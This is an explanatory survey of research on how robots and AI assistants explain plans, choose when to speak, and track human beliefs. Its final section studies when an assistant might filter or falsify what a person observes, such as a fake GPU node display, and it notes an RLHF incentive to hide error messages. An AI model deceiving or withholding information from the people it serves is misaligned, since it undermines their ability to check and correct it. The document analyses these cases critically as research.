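The large majority of those who asked for an explanation then answered correctly. But after a model patch or a minimally complete explanation, "best" was always the correct answer, so people who just trusted the robot would also have done well. The plan patches are a better test because on some maps they showed only that the route would work, and most participants recognised this. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, the study's plan patches were more informative than the original kind because they also covered one of the plans a person might have expected. Most participants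 found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

The study treats an explanation as a set of facts, but a robot has to tell them in some order. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Amy, who suggests a shopping trip to Monica. Monica replies that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday. The researchers collected explanations from people and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer which orders people prefer. They report that explanations in a preferred order improved performance and reduced mental effort.

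### Doing what the person expects

A robot can avoid explaining itself by choosing an *explicable* plan, one close to what the person already expects. The rescue robot could take the main corridor, but that would take 12 minutes instead of 7 by the west corridor. In other cases the expected plan may be impossible.

Sreedharan and colleagues combine the two approaches by choosing a plan and an explanation together to minimise

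α · (cost of the plan) + β · (cost of the explanation) + γ · (penalty for surprise)

The penalty depends on how far the plan is from the best one in the person's model after the explanation. Suppose that α is 1 and that γ is large enough to rule out any plan that would surprise the person. The robot then compares 12 minutes with no explanation against 7 minutes plus the burden of telling one fact, measured in minutes. It should explain if that burden is less than 5 minutes of the pair's time.

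In the 2018 study, the average figures for three kinds of plan were:

| Plan | Facts in the explanation | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the robot's model | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best in the person's model | none | 16 |

Avoiding explanation altogether nearly tripled the cost. The comparison is rough, though, because not every map had all three kinds of plan.

Participants asked for explanations much less often when the plan was already the best one on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time. Model reconciliation assumes that a person can find the best plan as well as the robot can, but these requests suggest that people sometimes can't, or don't trust their own answer. The penalty for mistakes also encouraged participants to check. The exact proportions are uncertain because Chakraborti and colleagues count 447 plans in this comparison, but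 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen only 324, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

In all these examples, the robot knows exactly where the person's model is wrong. If it is unsure, it can look for one explanation that works for every model the person might have. With k uncertain facts there are 2ᵏ such models, but Sreedharan and colleagues show that checking two is enough. If the robot's plan is optimal in the model where the most is possible, and still works in the model where the least is possible, it is optimal in every model.

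The rescue robot might not know whether the commander has heard about the east door. If it gives facts 1 and 3, the west corridor will look best to the commander either way. It could also ask first, and give only fact 1 if the commander thinks the door is locked. But it has to word the question carefully. In one of Sreedharan and colleagues' examples, the robot asks whether the person is aware that a path has collapsed, which tells the person that it has.

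*On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) replaces the single explanation with a dialogue. The robot first proposes its plan without an explanation. The person can accept the plan, point out that they already knew something, say which step wouldn't work, or offer a more efficient plan. The robot uses the reply to choose its next correction.

In the example, block a sits on block b, and the goal is to have b on a. The robot's plan takes four steps. The person proposes only stacking b on a, so the robot explains that it has to be holding b first. The person then proposes picking up b and stacking it, and the robot explains that nothing can be on top of b when it is picked up. Now the person agrees. They are still wrong about when a block can be lifted off another, but this doesn't affect the current task. The robot discovers the mistake only when it leads the person to propose an impossible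 plan for a different task.

Ho and Tran tested the method on 12 planning problems, each with six kinds of difference between the models. The dialogues took between one and seven rounds, and long explanations didn't necessarily need more rounds, since one with 41 changes took three. But the person was simulated by a program that always gave truthful answers, interpreted every message correctly, and recomputed the optimal plan after each correction. A real commander could ask "why not the main corridor?" but might not know which of their assumptions to mention.

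Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use the person's question itself as evidence of what they believe. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. Someone who asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup presumably thinks that it has seen the cup and knows how to grasp it. A language model compares the question with the robot's own records in four steps:

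1. If the robot doesn't know this kind of object, that is the explanation.
2. If the robot can in fact carry out the action now, it tells the person so.
3. If the robot hasn't located such an object nearby, it explains that.
4. If the action is waiting for some condition, such as a closed door being open, the robot names the condition. Otherwise it explains that it has no training for the action.

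The robot therefore doesn't need a complete model of the person. It also answers a simpler question than the rescue robot, because it explains why an action is unavailable rather than why a whole plan is best.

Besch and colleagues demonstrated the system on the real robot, where it answered every question correctly. They then ran 40 test scenes three times each in simulation:

| Task | Scenes | Accuracy |
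|---|---|---|
| Explain whether an object is in the robot's model | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which condition is unmet | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggest a wheelchair movement to help find an object | 16 | 78.1% |

Many of the errors in the second task came from odd names in the robot's records. A kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised accuracy to 92.4%. A model given the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks.

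The accuracy figures are averages of ratings by one of the researchers and by the language model that produced the answers. The two sets of ratings agreed closely, but neither rater was independent. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users, so it is unknown whether the explanations help them.

### When the person has the missing fact

Chakraborti and colleagues' original method only lets the robot correct the person. The researchers mention that the person could correct the robot in reply, but their algorithms don't include this step. If the robot is wrong, a successful explanation leaves the person with the same mistaken belief.

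Suppose a crew has cleared the main corridor and told the commander but not the robot. If the commander believes the robot's warning about rubble, the robot takes a 7-minute detour when 4 minutes would have been enough. If the commander objects, the warning has helped reveal the robot's false belief. Zakershahrak and colleagues also note that an explanation can lead to an error report.

A shorter explanation gives the person fewer chances to find such errors. Suppose the rubble is real but the robot is wrong about the ceiling, so the east wing is passable and takes 5 minutes. The robot knows that the door is open, and the commander knows from a camera that the ceiling is intact, so together they know enough to find the best route. But if the robot mentions only the rubble, they will agree on the west corridor and never discuss the east wing. If it gives the minimally monotonic explanation,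 it also mentions the ceiling, and the commander can correct the robot.

Besch and colleagues let the person correct the robot. If the robot refuses a task because its record shows the microwave as closed, the person can reply that it is open, and the robot updates the record. If the disagreement is about a missing object, the robot first checks its camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, it adds the object to its model because the person says it is there. In a demonstration, corrections like these allowed the robot to grasp a cup and a thermos bottle that it had previously failed to register. The corrections apply only to the present scene, and a user can't teach the robot a new skill this way.

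Accepting every correction has the opposite weakness, because a mistaken person can mislead a robot that was right. The robot could instead consider how reliable the person is. If the commander reports that the main corridor is clear, and the report is true with probability p, that route takes 4p + 12(1 − p) minutes on average. The west corridor takes 7 minutes, so the robot should follow the report if p is above 5/8.

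## Kitchen and household robots: when to speak and when to act

The rescue robot can explain its route before it sets off, but a robot working beside someone in a kitchen also has to keep deciding whether a remark is worth the interruption. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) presents CommPlan, a planner that decides if, when and what a robot should communicate.

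In one task, a person and a robot prepare four meals, each with a sandwich and a cup of juice. The person collects ingredients from a pantry, assembles each sandwich at station 1 or 2 and wraps it at station 3 or 4. The robot fills a cup at each of the four stations. They can't work at the same station at once, so each needs to know where the other is going. They agree about the facts and the goal, and the only thing the robot can't see is where the person will go next.

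### The price of a message

CommPlan combines four models:

- **The task.** This is a two-player MDP in which the pair loses reward at every step until the meals are ready, and loses more if they collide.
- **The messages and their costs.** The robot can inform ("I am going to location 3"), ask ("Where are you going?") or command ("Please make the next sandwich at location 2").
- **The person's responses.** The person answers a question with probability 0.9, and the answer that the robot registers is true with probability 0.9, since speech recognition makes mistakes.
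- **The person's choice of actions.** Unhelkar and colleagues learned this from recordings of three people who worked without any messages. They then added by hand the probability that a person follows a command, or avoids a station that the robot has said it is going to.

A message costs more if it comes soon after the last one. If the robot last spoke t seconds ago, and t is less than 3, the cost in points is

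15^(1 − t/3)

This deduction is 15 points immediately after a message, 6.1 after one second, 2.5 after two, and 1 from three seconds on. When the robot announces where it is going, it also earns a bonus if it goes there and receives a penalty if it doesn't.

The planner treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which the robot can't directly observe the person's destination. Every 0.3 seconds, the robot uses the person's movements and answers to update the probability of each destination, searches through possible futures, and picks either a movement or a message. It scores both on the same scale, so it can directly compare speaking with staying silent.

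Suppose the robot plans to fill the cup at station 1, and it and the person would together lose 10 points if they met there. The robot estimates a probability p that the person is going there, and a probability of 0.8 that they would obey a command to use station 2. On average, they lose 10p points if the robot stays silent, and 2p plus the penalty for the message if it gives the command. The robot should therefore speak when p is above 0.125 if it has been quiet for three seconds, but only when p is above 0.76 if it spoke one second ago.

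### The shared-kitchen experiment

Unhelkar and colleagues tested the planner with 15 people and a real robot arm, using toy ingredients and candy in place of juice. Each person prepared the meals twice with each of three robots, in random order. One robot stayed silent, one followed hand-written rules, and one used CommPlan. The rule-based robot asked when every destination had a probability below 0.35, announced each new activity, gave a command if it expected a conflict while the person was at the pantry, and never spoke twice within three seconds.

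| Robot | Team reward | Time (seconds) | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312 | 98.7 | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned significantly more reward than both silence (p < 0.05) and the rules (p < 0.01). Differences in time (p = 0.11) and in participants' ratings of the collaboration were not significant. The evidence on safety is indirect because Unhelkar and colleagues don't report collisions separately. Collisions lower the reward, so having fewer of them may explain part of CommPlan's advantage. A safety stop also halted each of the three robots whenever it came within 10 centimetres of the person.

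CommPlan performed best, even though it sent one more message on average than the rule-following robot. It sometimes repeated itself, and in one recorded session it announced the same intention twice. The comparison between the two robots doesn't isolate the effect of message timing, because the rule-following robot planned its movements as if it couldn't communicate, while CommPlan chose movements and messages together. A robot that tells someone to use station 2 can then plan to have station 1 to itself, and much of CommPlan's advantage may come from this coordination.

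In a later study, *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), twelve people worked in a simulated home with an agent that chose when to speak, one that never spoke, and one that sent a message before every physical action. In interviews, they said that constant messages disrupted their work, while silence made the agent's intentions unclear and the agent harder to trust.

### Commands and reasons

CommPlan's commands tell a person what to do without saying why. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) compares commands with statements of the robot's reasons. In the task, a person and a robot called HERB have to rotate a table before carrying it out of a room. HERB should end up facing the door so that its camera can see the exit. People who don't know this may want to turn the table the other way, and the table won't move while the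 person and robot disagree.

The robot's planner estimates two traits of the person. *Adaptability* is the probability that they switch to the robot's direction after a disagreement, and *compliance* is the probability that they switch after a command. The better direction earns 20 points and the worse one 15, and each step of delay reduces the value by 10%. If the robot gives way at once, the pair gets 15. If it first spends a step on a command, which the person follows with probability c, the pair gets on average

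0.9 × [20c + 15(1 − c)]

This is more than 15 when c is above 1/3. The planner makes the same kind of comparison as this simplified calculation but looks further ahead. If a person ignores both the robot's push and its command, the robot gives way.

Nikolaidis and colleagues ran the experiment online. Participants pressed a button to choose a direction and watched a video of the result. The instructions made the worse direction look closer. The main analysis covered 151 people in three groups, after the researchers removed those who already preferred the robot's direction or failed an attention check. Each of two follow-up studies added 52 people. The robot spoke only to people who kept disagreeing with it, but the percentages cover everyone in each group:

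| What the robot could say | People who switched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | 94% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The command did significantly better than both silence (p < 0.001) and the first statement (p = 0.003), which was a vague claim to know best. The first statement did not do significantly better than silence. The reason about the camera did better than the first statement (p = 0.024). Nikolaidis and colleagues did not compare the camera reason with the command directly, and they differed by only three people out of 52.

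Participants also rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Ratings after the command policy were equivalent to those for the silent robot, to within half a point. The test did not establish the same for the first statement, and Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that this statement failed to retain trust. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the result, which leaves a difference of half a point possible but does not show one. Trust seemed higher with the camera reason than with the first statement, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.095).

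One likely explanation is that people could not check HERB's claim to know best or learn from it which way to turn. Some participants commented that the robot thought it knew better than humans. People who received a command often came up with a reason for it themselves, and one guessed correctly that the robot wanted to see the doorway. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier driving study, in which messages such as "there is an obstacle ahead" worked better than messages such as "the car is braking". A driver can check a message about an obstacle by looking at the road.

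Commands may not work as well when people have more at stake. Participants earned 50 cents, moved no furniture, and had no strong reason to prefer their own direction. The robot was also right. If it had been wrong, a command that everyone obeyed would have led them all to the worse choice. Nikolaidis and colleagues mention a simulated fire alarm in which people followed a robot labelled as an emergency guide, some of them minutes after seeing it navigate badly.

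A command also settles only one decision, so a person who obeys without knowing about the camera may need another command in the next room. Knowing the reason, they can choose the right direction there themselves. A reason also gives them a chance to correct the robot, as in the rescue example. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that in repeated tasks, it may sometimes be better to let the person learn by watching the robot fail to find the exit.

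### Keeping track of what a person has seen

HERB's partner lacked a fact about the robot, but people in a household also miss things that happen while they are in another room. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) describes a planner that predicts what a person will believe at each step of a plan, based on what they have and haven't seen.

The planner divides facts into two kinds. *Observable* facts, like the position of a coffee cup, are visible to anyone in the right place. *Inferrable* facts, like whether someone has put sugar in the coffee, are known only to those who saw the action that caused them. The person's beliefs change when they act, watch the robot act, look around a room, or hear something from the robot.

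A false belief is *relevant* if it changes which actions the person could take next, or what those actions would do. The planner then searches for the smallest set of facts that would remove the problem. It tries single facts first, as the rescue robot did with its explanations.

Suppose a person and a robot are cooking pasta. The robot has to turn on the stove and salt the water. The person has to fetch the pasta from the next room and pour it in, but only after the robot has done both tasks. The person can see whether the stove is on but can only infer whether the water is salted.

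| Step | What happens | Person thinks the stove is | Person thinks the water is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person leaves to fetch the pasta | off | unsalted |
| 2 | The robot turns on the stove and adds salt | off | unsalted |
| 3 | The person comes back and looks around | on | unsalted |
| 4 | The robot says that it has added salt | on | salted |
| 5 | The person pours in the pasta | on | salted |

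Without step 4, the person would wait for the robot to add salt, and the robot would have nothing left to do. The planner can predict this deadlock before anyone moves. At step 3, the false belief is relevant because it keeps the person from pouring in the pasta, which they could do if they knew the facts. The robot doesn't mention the stove, because the person can see it.

If the robot had salted the water before the person left, it wouldn't have needed to say anything. It also wouldn't need to speak if the pasta were already in the kitchen but the person thought it was next door, because the planner assumes the person would see the packet before setting off.

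Favier and colleagues compared this planner with an earlier version that assumed everyone immediately knows about every action. They tested both planners on the cooking task and on another in which the pair fills boxes with balls, puts a sticker on each box and sends it off. Each task had 512 starting situations, and the person began with a false belief in seven out of eight of them.

| Task | Earlier planner succeeds | New planner succeeds | New plans that include a message |
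|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 18.6% | 100% | 54.9% |
| Boxes | 25.0% | 100% | 68.8% |

The earlier planner always succeeds when the person's initial beliefs are correct, but it succeeded in only about 7% of the cooking situations with a false belief and 14% of the box situations. About four in five of its failures involved an impossible action, such as fetching pasta from a room where there was none, and the rest were deadlocks. The new planner needed a message in well under seven-eighths of situations because the person often corrected their belief by looking around.

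No people took part, so the perfect score shows only that the plans work if people notice and infer exactly what the planner predicts. A real cook might not notice that the stove is on, or might taste the water. The planner also treats people as certain of their beliefs. It corrects every relevant error immediately, without estimating how much harm the error would do. CommPlan's cost formula would be one way to weigh that harm.

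*MindHelper* (2026) describes a household robot that intervenes later, only when a false belief stops the person from making progress. It then takes the smallest helpful action. In the paper's example, David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, so the robot brings it to him from the refrigerator. This avoids needless remarks, but David has already wasted time searching. A robot that had predicted his mistake could have told him sooner.

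### Telling, waiting or acting in view

Someone who leaves a robot at work will usually expect it to have done something by the time they return, without knowing exactly what. The planner in Shekhar, Favier and Alami's *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) therefore keeps a list of everything the person thinks the robot might have done. When the person returns, the planner removes the possibilities that they can now rule out.

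In one example, a red cube is on the main table and a white cube is on another table. There are also two opaque boxes, and cubes from different tables must go into different boxes. While the person fetches the white cube, the robot puts the red one into box 1. As far as the person knows, the red cube could still be on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2. When they return, they see that it isn't on the table or in the robot's hand, but they can't see which box it is in, so they still don't know which box to use for the white cube.

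The robot can tell the person that box 2 is empty, or wait for them to ask. If there is also a yellow cube on the main table, the robot can instead wait until the person returns and put that cube into box 1 while they watch. Cubes from the same table belong in the same box, so the person can work out that the red cube is in box 1 too.

If the robot acts where the person can see it, it doesn't need to send a message, but it has to postpone something it could have done while the person was away. Waiting is the better choice if the delay hinders the pair less than an interruption would. If the boxes are transparent, the person can see where the red cube is, so the robot has no reason to send a message or wait.

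The method's weakness is that the number of possibilities grows quickly. If the robot could do any of three things at each of four steps, the person might have to consider 81 sequences of actions. Planning took 14 seconds with two cubes, opaque boxes and at most two robot actions during the person's absence. With three cubes and at most four actions, it took about three and a half hours. The planner does this work in advance. CommPlan chooses its next move in 0.3 seconds, but it doesn't track what the person thinks the robot has done. Shekhar and colleagues report only computational tests, so there is no evidence yet that people draw the intended conclusion from the yellow cube.

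### What does the person think the robot is about to do?

A robot's movements can also show where it is going. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an AI who need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. They can see each other but not talk, and the hydrant is the closest tool to the person. If the AI expects the person to take the closest tool regardless of what the AI does, it will go the long way round to the extinguisher.

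Suppose the AI is 3 steps from the hydrant and 8 from the extinguisher, and the person is 2 steps from the hydrant and 4 from the extinguisher. If the AI fetches the extinguisher, the pair needs 8 steps to collect both tools. If the AI heads for the hydrant, and the person notices and goes for the extinguisher, they need only 4. The AI's actions here are hints to the person, while in the assistance games described earlier the hints could come from the person's actions.

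To plan such a hint, the AI has to predict how the person will interpret it. Yu and colleagues use a *level-k* model, an idea from economics that classifies players by how many steps they reason about each other. A level-0 player ignores everyone else. A level-1 player assumes that the others are level 0 and infers their goals from what they do, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) · Π π(move | position, goal)

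Here π is the level-0 policy that the person has in mind when watching the AI. In the standard version, that policy always takes a shortest path, so one step off the shortest path to the hydrant would convince the person that the AI isn't going there. Yu and colleagues replace this policy with a neural network trained to imitate the moves of real people, who often wander. If people heading for the hydrant go up 70% of the time and those heading for the extinguisher 20%, one move up raises the probability that the AI is heading for the hydrant from 50% to 78%. A second raises it to 92%.

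### Testing movements as signals

Yu and colleagues tested the idea with people on an 8 by 8 grid. The person and the AI could each reach a star or a triangle, and they scored only if both reached the same shape without colliding. In the first experiment, 190 people played 30 games each with a goal the researchers assigned. In the test data, a model that assumed people take the shortest path correctly predicted 45% of their moves, and the neural network predicted 79%.

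In the second experiment, 300 people watched recorded moves and guessed where each player was going. When the AI had not been trained to make its goal clear, they were right only 55 to 60% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Yu and colleagues then trained other versions of the AI with a bonus for moves that would reveal the goal to a level-1 observer. People guessed the goals of these versions more accurately, and did best when the observer in training used the neural network instead of shortest paths.

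The main experiment assigned 400 people to five AI designs. One learned by playing with copies of itself, and two learned from varied groups of artificial partners. The fourth trained with a simulated person who ignored its moves, and the fifth with one who tried to interpret them. The fifth scored significantly higher with real people than any of the others (p < 0.0001 against the fourth). A separate experiment with 300 people on a simpler grid gave a similar result.

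In one layout, the fifth AI began by moving up, which signalled that it was going to the star, and 10 out of 12 people went to the star too. The AI trained with copies of itself moved down, which was ambiguous, and only 5 out of 13 people chose the same goal. In another layout, most of the AIs waited for the person to commit to a goal, and these two AIs did equally well.

At first sight it is odd that the AI gains from being read by people who can barely read it. But the poor guesses came from watching players who weren't trying to be clear. The fifth AI learned with a partner who responded to its moves, so it had a reason to choose moves that were easy to interpret. Simulations also show what happens if the person pays no attention:

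| Simulated person | AI trained with a partner who ignores it | AI trained with a partner who reads its moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Reads the AI's moves | 0.66 | 0.77 |

If the person at the fire ignores the AI and takes the hydrant, the AI has gone the wrong way and must turn back for the extinguisher. As with the pragmatic assistant earlier, the method does harm when the partner doesn't behave as expected. The real participants evidently watched the AI closely enough to make the method worthwhile, but they earned a bonus for matching it and couldn't talk to it. A household robot that can speak could say "I'll get the hydrant" instead.

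Yu and colleagues also assume that the way people interpret an AI doesn't change, though people may get better at it with experience.

### Showing people what the robot believes about them

A robot can show people what it thinks their goal is, instead of making its own goal clear. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) tested this in a game where a person works at one of several locations and an AI has to fetch the right tool. Some participants didn't see the AI's beliefs, some always saw a list of the goals it still considered possible, and some could open the list when they wanted. Seeing the AI's beliefs made the collaboration feel better but did not improve performance. The participants already knew their own goal, so the list could help only if it led them to move in a way that made the goal clearer to the AI.

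People's beliefs about an AI's ability affect performance more directly, because they influence who does the work. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they gave it a task. Their confidence in themselves made no further difference once the analysis accounted for those beliefs. A person who underestimates a robot may therefore keep doing jobs that it could do better, even if its movements clearly show where it is going.

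## The software-installation examples: when a helpful assistant withholds information

The kitchen robots could inform a person by speaking or by acting in view, but an assistant can also reduce what a person sees, for example by leaving items off a list. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied whether an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person would ever have reason to do this. They found three reasons and illustrated them with small examples about installing and running software.

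In a *partially observable assistance game*, as in the fully observed game, both players receive the same reward and only the person knows the reward parameter θ, but the players may not see the whole state. After each step, each player receives an observation that depends on the new state and on both players' actions. The assistant can therefore know facts that the person doesn't, and its actions can change what the person sees. Finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, because the coordinator's shortcut requires θ to be the only private information.

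One observation is *less informative* than another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the state. For example, a blurred copy of a photograph is less informative than the sharp original, because anyone can make the copy from the original but nobody can recover the original from the copy. An action is *observation-interfering* if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative observation. Closing the shutters against a storm doesn't count, even though it blocks the view, because leaving them open would let the rain in.

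### Turning on the logging

In the first example, keeping the person informed leads to a better result. An assistant is installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation succeeds half the time. The assistant can turn logging on first, which shows the person a success or failure message, or leave it off, which shows them nothing. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't.

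Without logging, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2), so the person doesn't run it and the pair earns 0. With logging, the person runs it only after a success, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures.

Emmons and colleagues contrast this with Lang and colleagues' earlier result that reinforcement learning from human feedback can give a system an incentive to hide error messages. In the assistance game, the reward depends on whether CUDA is installed, not on a rater's opinion.

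The example illustrates a theorem about assistants with no private information, meaning that the person's observations always determine what the assistant has observed. In this case, some optimal pair of policies contains no interfering actions, and the person in that pair can take every observation at face value. The proof replaces each interfering action with a more informative one. A person who did well with the blurred photograph can blur the sharp one themselves and act as before, so the pair does no worse. The argument requires the person to respond optimally to the assistant.

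### A filtered list of versions

Hiding information becomes useful when the assistant knows something it can't say. Suppose a person asks a computer which versions of CUDA are available. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some are compatible with the other software on the machine. The person can see which are available, and the assistant can see which are compatible. The assistant can remove versions from the list before the person sees it, but it can't send a message. The pair earns 1 if the person installs a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

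The assistant should remove every incompatible version. In Emmons and colleagues' formal model, all combinations of working and incompatible versions are equally likely, as long as at least one version works. A person choosing from the full list would get a working version about 53% of the time, while a person choosing from the filtered list would always get one. The person doesn't need to know about the filter, because they can install any version they see.

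Each removal is an interfering action, because leaving the version on the list would give the person more information and change nothing else. Every optimal pair of policies in this game includes interfering actions, which seems to contradict the classical result that free information never hurts a rational decision maker.

How informative the filtered list is depends on what the person knows about the assistant. If they know that it removed some versions but not why, they have lost information. If they know that it removes exactly the incompatible ones, they can tell from the filtered list which versions work, which they couldn't tell from the full list. They no longer learn which incompatible versions are available, but the filtered list still isn't less informative in the formal sense, because nobody could produce it from the full list alone.

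Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, for policies. A policy interferes with observations if another policy has the same effects and immediate rewards but gives more informative observations to a person who knows the policy. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference. They prove this by choosing, from the assistant's optimal policies, the one that leaves the person least uncertain about the state. A more informative policy with the same effects and rewards would also be optimal, since the person could ignore the extra information, but it would leave them less uncertain, which contradicts the choice.

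Under this second definition, doing nothing can also be interference. If an assistant knows a door is locked, it could show the person by visibly trying the handle. If it doesn't try, and trying would have no other effect, it has withheld information.

An assistant can also inform a person by replacing a reading. In another of their examples, a display shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. An assistant with better information about the temperature replaces that number with its own estimate. Each replacement is an interfering action, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns more than they would from the original display. The exaggerated tilt indicator in Reddy and colleagues' lander game informed people similarly.

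An assistant doesn't need to filter the list if it can tell the person everything it observes. In that case, some optimal pair of policies contains no interfering actions, and the person can take their observations at face value. The theorem assumes that communicating takes no time or effort and that the person understands the messages. Emmons and colleagues expect both assumptions to fail at times in practice, so an assistant that can send text may still have reason to filter. For example, a full compatibility report on ten versions might take more time to read than it saves.

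### A false choice between computing nodes

An assistant may also need to learn a person's preferences. Suppose a person is choosing between two nodes on a computing cluster to run a job. A node may be built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs may come from AMD or Intel. The person has a strong preference between GPU and CPU nodes and a weak one between AMD and Intel. The assistant doesn't know either preference, and it will later have to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for another of the person's jobs.

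If today's choice is between a GPU node and a CPU node, the assistant can learn which type the person prefers by watching them choose. If both are CPU nodes, it can learn only whether the person prefers AMD or Intel. But it can change the display so that one of them looks like a GPU node, and the choice will then reveal whether the person prefers GPU or CPU nodes, which is the stronger preference.

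In Emmons and colleagues' numbers, the right node is worth 1 today and 10 later, and the wrong one is worth 0. If both of today's nodes have CPUs and all preferences are equally likely, the average rewards are:

| What happens | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display is true and the person picks their favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The display is false and the person picks their favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
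| The display is true and the person's pick is a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The display is true and the person states their preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With the false display, the person gets their preferred processor only half the time today, but the assistant always chooses correctly later. The third row is an honest alternative with the same reward. The person could pick node 1 to mean "I prefer GPUs" and node 2 to mean "I prefer CPUs", regardless of which node they would rather use today. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because the person and the assistant would have to agree on the code in advance. With Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms, a pair might learn such a code through repeated play, but only over many rounds.

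Knowing the assistant's policy removed the interference in the filtered-list example, but it doesn't here. A person who knows about the false displays still can't tell whether the GPU node on the screen is real. They have reason to pick their favourite anyway, because it might be real.

Emmons and colleagues say that a person *acts naively* if, whenever their choice has no effect on the state, they choose whatever gives the most immediate reward, even if another choice would tell the assistant more. They prove that in some games, in every optimal pair of policies, either the person doesn't act naively or the assistant interferes under both definitions. This holds even if the assistant can send the person any message, because the person has the missing information. If both can send messages freely, there is an optimal pair in which the person acts naively and takes observations at face value,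 and the assistant never interferes.

The last row of the table shows why asking a question is usually better. Asking yields 11 minus the burden of asking and answering, so the false display is worthwhile only if that burden is more than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues reply that they have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where asking each time would be cumbersome. But one answer about GPUs could settle many later decisions, just as one false display could. The example therefore supports giving people an easy way to state their preferences more than it supports deceiving them about their options.

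### The summary and the manual

Even when neither side has private information, an assistant may withhold facts from someone who makes mistakes. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a person has to run a command with one of two flags (settings that change what the command does). One flag is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the person a one-page summary of which flag is better, or the full manual, which also covers how much better it is.

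A perfectly rational person would choose correctly with either document. Suppose instead that the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. After reading the summary, they value the better flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7. The table shows how often they choose it:

| Document | True value of better flag | Value the person expects | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1 or 7 | 4 | 98.2% |
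| Manual | 7 | 7 | 99.9% |
| Manual | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |

The expected rewards are:

Summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

Manual: ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

The manual makes the person slightly more careful when the choice matters a lot and much less careful when it matters little. The added care gains 0.06 on average, and the reduced care loses 0.13.

Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread. The calculation doesn't include that effect, because the person in it reads both documents perfectly. The summary is better in the calculation only because it hides that the choice is sometimes unimportant. Someone who found the manual confusing might benefit much more from the summary, but the example doesn't show how much more.

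The result also depends on β:

| β | Summary | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

Below a β of about 0.77, the manual is better, so the people who make the most mistakes should get more information. Emmons and colleagues prove a more general result for single decisions. Extra information never lowers the expected reward when β is small enough, but when β is large enough, the reward falls if the information reveals only how much better the best option is. In the flag example, the summary never beats the manual by more than about 0.09, and at β = 0.5 it does worse by 0.19. An assistant that isn't sure how error-prone the person is therefore has little to gain by withholding the manual.

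They also prove that for every positive β, there is a game in which the assistant must interfere, under both definitions, to get the best result from a person with that β. This follows from scaling the rewards in the example. For instance, flags worth 2 and 14 lead to the same choices at β = 0.5 as flags worth 1 and 7 do at β = 1.

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about people who choose well but for whom paying attention takes effort. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) proves that a well-meaning adviser can be sure that disclosing everything is best only if the decision involves a single issue. With more than one, the adviser may do better to withhold some information so that the person attends to the rest. The flag example has two issues, which flag is better and by how much, and only the first should affect the choice.

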